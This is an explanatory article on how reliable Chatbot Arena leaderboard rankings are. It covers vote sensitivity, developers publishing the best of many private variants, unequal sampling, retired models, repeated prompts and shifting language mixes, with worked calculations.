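Neither human nor model judges consistently produced more stable rankings. On Arena's text prompts, changing which model ranked first took fewer votes with human judges, but on MT-Bench it took fewer with a model judge.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because experts judged carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also has only six models, so the average model takes part in a third of all comparisons, compared with less than 5% in the Arena dataset, which has at least 45 models. The same share of all votes can therefore be a much larger share of one model's votes on Arena than on MT-Bench.

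The leaders were also unusually close on Arena. By the calculation above, two surprising losses lower a model's rating by about half a point, while a model with 3,000 votes has a confidence interval of about 14 points either way. When Huang and colleagues left out every comparison involving the second-place model, changing first place took 38 votes instead of 2. When they left out the second to fifth models, it took 63.

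### Why the worst case differs from sampling error

Randomly removed votes are rarely exactly the ones that matter most. In each of 100 trials, Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575. The leader stayed first in 77 trials. When they removed a random 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. In all the other datasets, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

A well-supported lead can depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes against B. That lead is twice its standard error, about the usual threshold for a real difference, but removing 201 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, would reverse it. With a million votes, 501,000 wins would be equally strong evidence, but removing 0.2% of the votes would reverse the lead. So the fact that removing a small percentage of votes would reverse a ranking is not enough to show that the ranking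 is unreliable.

Even when models with overlapping confidence intervals could share a rank, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes was still enough to change which models shared first place. Any cut-off has this problem, because a small change can bring in a model that was just outside it.

The two-vote result mainly shows that the two previews were practically tied, which their confidence intervals would also show. The method is more useful as an audit, because it identifies votes for evaluators to inspect. But if they delete only the odd votes that hurt one model, they will bias the ranking in that model's favour.

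Careless voting affects rankings more when it is common. In a test from *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), described by Huang and colleagues, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. A few hundred deliberately dishonest votes can also be enough to change the top ranks.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Developers who test unreleased models on Arena can try several versions, release one and keep the other versions' scores private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025 by asking anonymous models who had made them. Meta's 27 appeared shortly before the release of Llama 4, and Meta had 16 more on Arena's image leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model may be wrong about who made it. Several of the researchers worked at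 Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on Arena.

Publishing only the highest score among several variants inflates a rating even if the variants are identical. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 11 points after 1,000 votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. On average, the highest score exceeds the true one by this standard deviation multiplied by 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

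| Identical variants | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

At 3 points per place, testing 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would gain a developer about four places.

The researchers tried a small version of this on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. This is correct, but a developer who published only the higher score would still gain four places from noise.

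The two sides disagreed more about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers chose this variation arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points.

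The calculation above supports Arena's figure, giving a gain of 14 points without ties and about 12 if 30% of votes are ties. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of 27 points, about four times the random error after 3,000 votes. The larger figures therefore rely mostly on the assumption that the variants really differ in quality.

When the variants do differ in quality, some of the gain is real. Suppose a developer tests ten variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 18 points above the average variant's true score. About 13 of those points reflect a better model and 5 are luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. But if only some developers know that they can test many variants, those developers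 gain an advantage even if every published score is accurate.

Readers also lose information when scores go unpublished. Arena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this ignores the main problem, which is that developers can choose which model to release based on scores nobody else sees.

### Fresh votes and later rules

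New votes gradually reduce the part of a score that came from luck, because a model that was lucky in testing is no more likely to be lucky again. If a score is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the error to about 8 points on average. Dropping the old votes removes that error completely. In July 2026, Arena rescored Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

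In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The preliminary-score rule it introduced in September 2025 is broader, because it applies to any model tested anonymously before release.

Arena's current policy still lets developers test several variants and keep the results private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to a few variants, such as three at a time. Under a rule Arena has since tightened, a developer that wants a score published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

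A developer could also release several near-identical models publicly and benefit from whichever ranks highest, since each copy is another chance of a lucky score. Hays and colleagues simulated this by treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones and drawing new votes from them. Adding a single copy raised some models by seven places or more, counting the better of the two copies. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair. This effect can occur even when preferences fit Bradley–Terry, unlike the earlier example in which copies changed the winner.

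Their proposed remedy is to have developers rank their own models in advance. No model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two identical models, which score 1052 and 1069. If it ranked the 1069 copy first, its top score is 1069; otherwise, both copies get 1052. The developer can't know which copy will score higher by chance, so on average it gains almost nothing from submitting both.

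This method relies on developers knowing which of their models are better and reporting it honestly. A developer might rank a cheap model above a stronger, expensive one so that a low score for the expensive model doesn't lower the cheap model's score. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that applies the developer's ranking only when the models' confidence intervals overlap.

### Unequal exposure and retired models

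*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while a model from the small developer Reka took part in at most 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

A model that appears in Arena more often gets a more precise score, and its developer gets more of Arena's prompts to learn from. To test how useful those prompts are, researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

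Arena objected that this test used a model judge and 500 fixed prompts, so it doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. The test does suggest that access to the prompts can improve a model on Arena's kind of task without improving it elsewhere. A higher score would then be accurate for Arena's users but misleading for people with other needs.

Retiring models can distort a ranking when the mix of prompts is changing. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on another. Suppose the first type makes up 80% of prompts in one period and 20% in the next, with equal numbers of votes in each period. If D stays for both periods, B wins 55% of their comparisons, a lead of about 35 rating points. If D is retired after the first period, B wins 76%, a lead of about 200 points. In the simulation, which had four models, removing D halfway through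 also changed the order of the other three.

A second simulation compared seven models of known strength, using 2,000 votes. Bradley–Terry recovered the correct order when any two models could be paired, but put the four weakest in the wrong order when only some pairings were allowed.

These simulations show what could happen but don't measure how much it has affected Arena. The researchers found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena had listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it retires, and its more even sampling should reduce the problem for the models that remain. A retired model's score still reflects the prompts and opponents it faced before it was retired.

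### Repeated and uninformative prompts

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) grouped the prompts from 135,634 Arena votes by topic. About 30% concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were just greetings, such as "hi there", yet users picked a winner for 79% of them. Users asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry".

These examples have little effect on scores. Greetings make up less than 1% of the votes. The strawberry question makes up 0.15%, an average of about eight votes for each of the 53 models in the data. A model that won all eight instead of half would gain about half a point. That could separate two tied leaders but would rarely move a model further.

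Prompts on Arena often repeat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing exact and near duplicates within each month would have cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. This repetition could change scores if some models are especially good at the repeated prompts. It also lets developers use one month's prompts to prepare for some of the next month's.

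Broader filtering seems to have had little effect on the order. In January 2026, Arena began more consistently filtering out poor-quality votes and votes where a model's name had been revealed. It reported minimal changes in rank, though the scores of models with few votes could change more.

### Selecting harder prompts

Some filters deliberately change what a leaderboard measures. Arena's "Hard" category contains about a third of its prompts. In November 2025, Arena added an "Expert" category, which selects prompts for specificity and depth of reasoning and contains only 5.5% of all prompts. Arena says expert prompts separate models more sharply.

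Ranking models on fewer votes widens the confidence intervals, so the gaps between models have to be much larger to be equally clear. Keeping a third of the votes makes the intervals 1.7 times as wide, and keeping 5.5%, as the expert category does, makes them 4.3 times as wide. For the expert category to separate the first and twentieth models as clearly as the full ranking does, their gap would have to grow from 56 points to about 240, which means the first model would have to beat the twentieth 80% of the time instead of 58%. A new model with 1,000 votes would have only about 55 on expert prompts, giving an interval of about 92 points either way.

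The definition of a category can also change. In October 2025 Arena narrowed its coding category to exclude prompts that looked like code but were not about coding, and applied the new rule to old votes too. A coding ranking published before then may therefore differ from a current one even if nobody has cast a new vote.

### A different mix of languages

The mix of languages in Arena prompts has changed considerably over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025.

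When two models are fairly close, the effect on their gap is roughly

change in A's lead = change in the share of a prompt type × (A's lead on that type − A's lead on other prompts).

Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points on English prompts and trails by 40 on prompts in other languages. A leads by about 36 points overall if 23.9% of prompts are in other languages, but by about 16 if 43.5% are. That 20-point drop equals about seven places near the top of the ranking, although neither model has changed. If A instead led by 50 points in other languages, the same shift in prompts would change its overall lead by only 2 points.

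Deliberately chosen prompts can have larger effects. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested adding up to 10,000 prompts, about 10% of the votes, in languages that favoured particular models. Some models rose by as many as 15 places. Choosing prompts by type, such as mathematics or creative writing, raised models by up to 14 places. These are the largest gains across many models, and the models that rose most started well below the top, so ordinary changes in the prompt mix would usually have smaller effects.

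Voters' standards can change too. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose for unchanged pairs of models. The rise appeared in every prompt language, so a change in the mix of languages cannot explain it. Among the languages they named, it ranged from 1.5 to 3.75 percentage points a month.

Arena counts these votes as ties, so they can shrink the gaps between models. Suppose model A wins 60% of the votes that name a winner between it and model B. If the share of ties rises from 20% to 40%, A's lead falls from 56 points to 42. The extra ties alone would not put B ahead, but they make scores harder to compare when the votes for different models come from different times.

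Jung and colleagues propose letting readers choose the prompt mix. Their website shows the topics behind Arena's votes and recalculates the ranking when a reader selects or reweights them. A study with ten people suggested that it helped them choose models for their own needs. With this kind of tool, someone who works only in English could see A's 60-point lead over B, instead of the 36 or 16 points that Arena's overall ranking would show, depending on the year.
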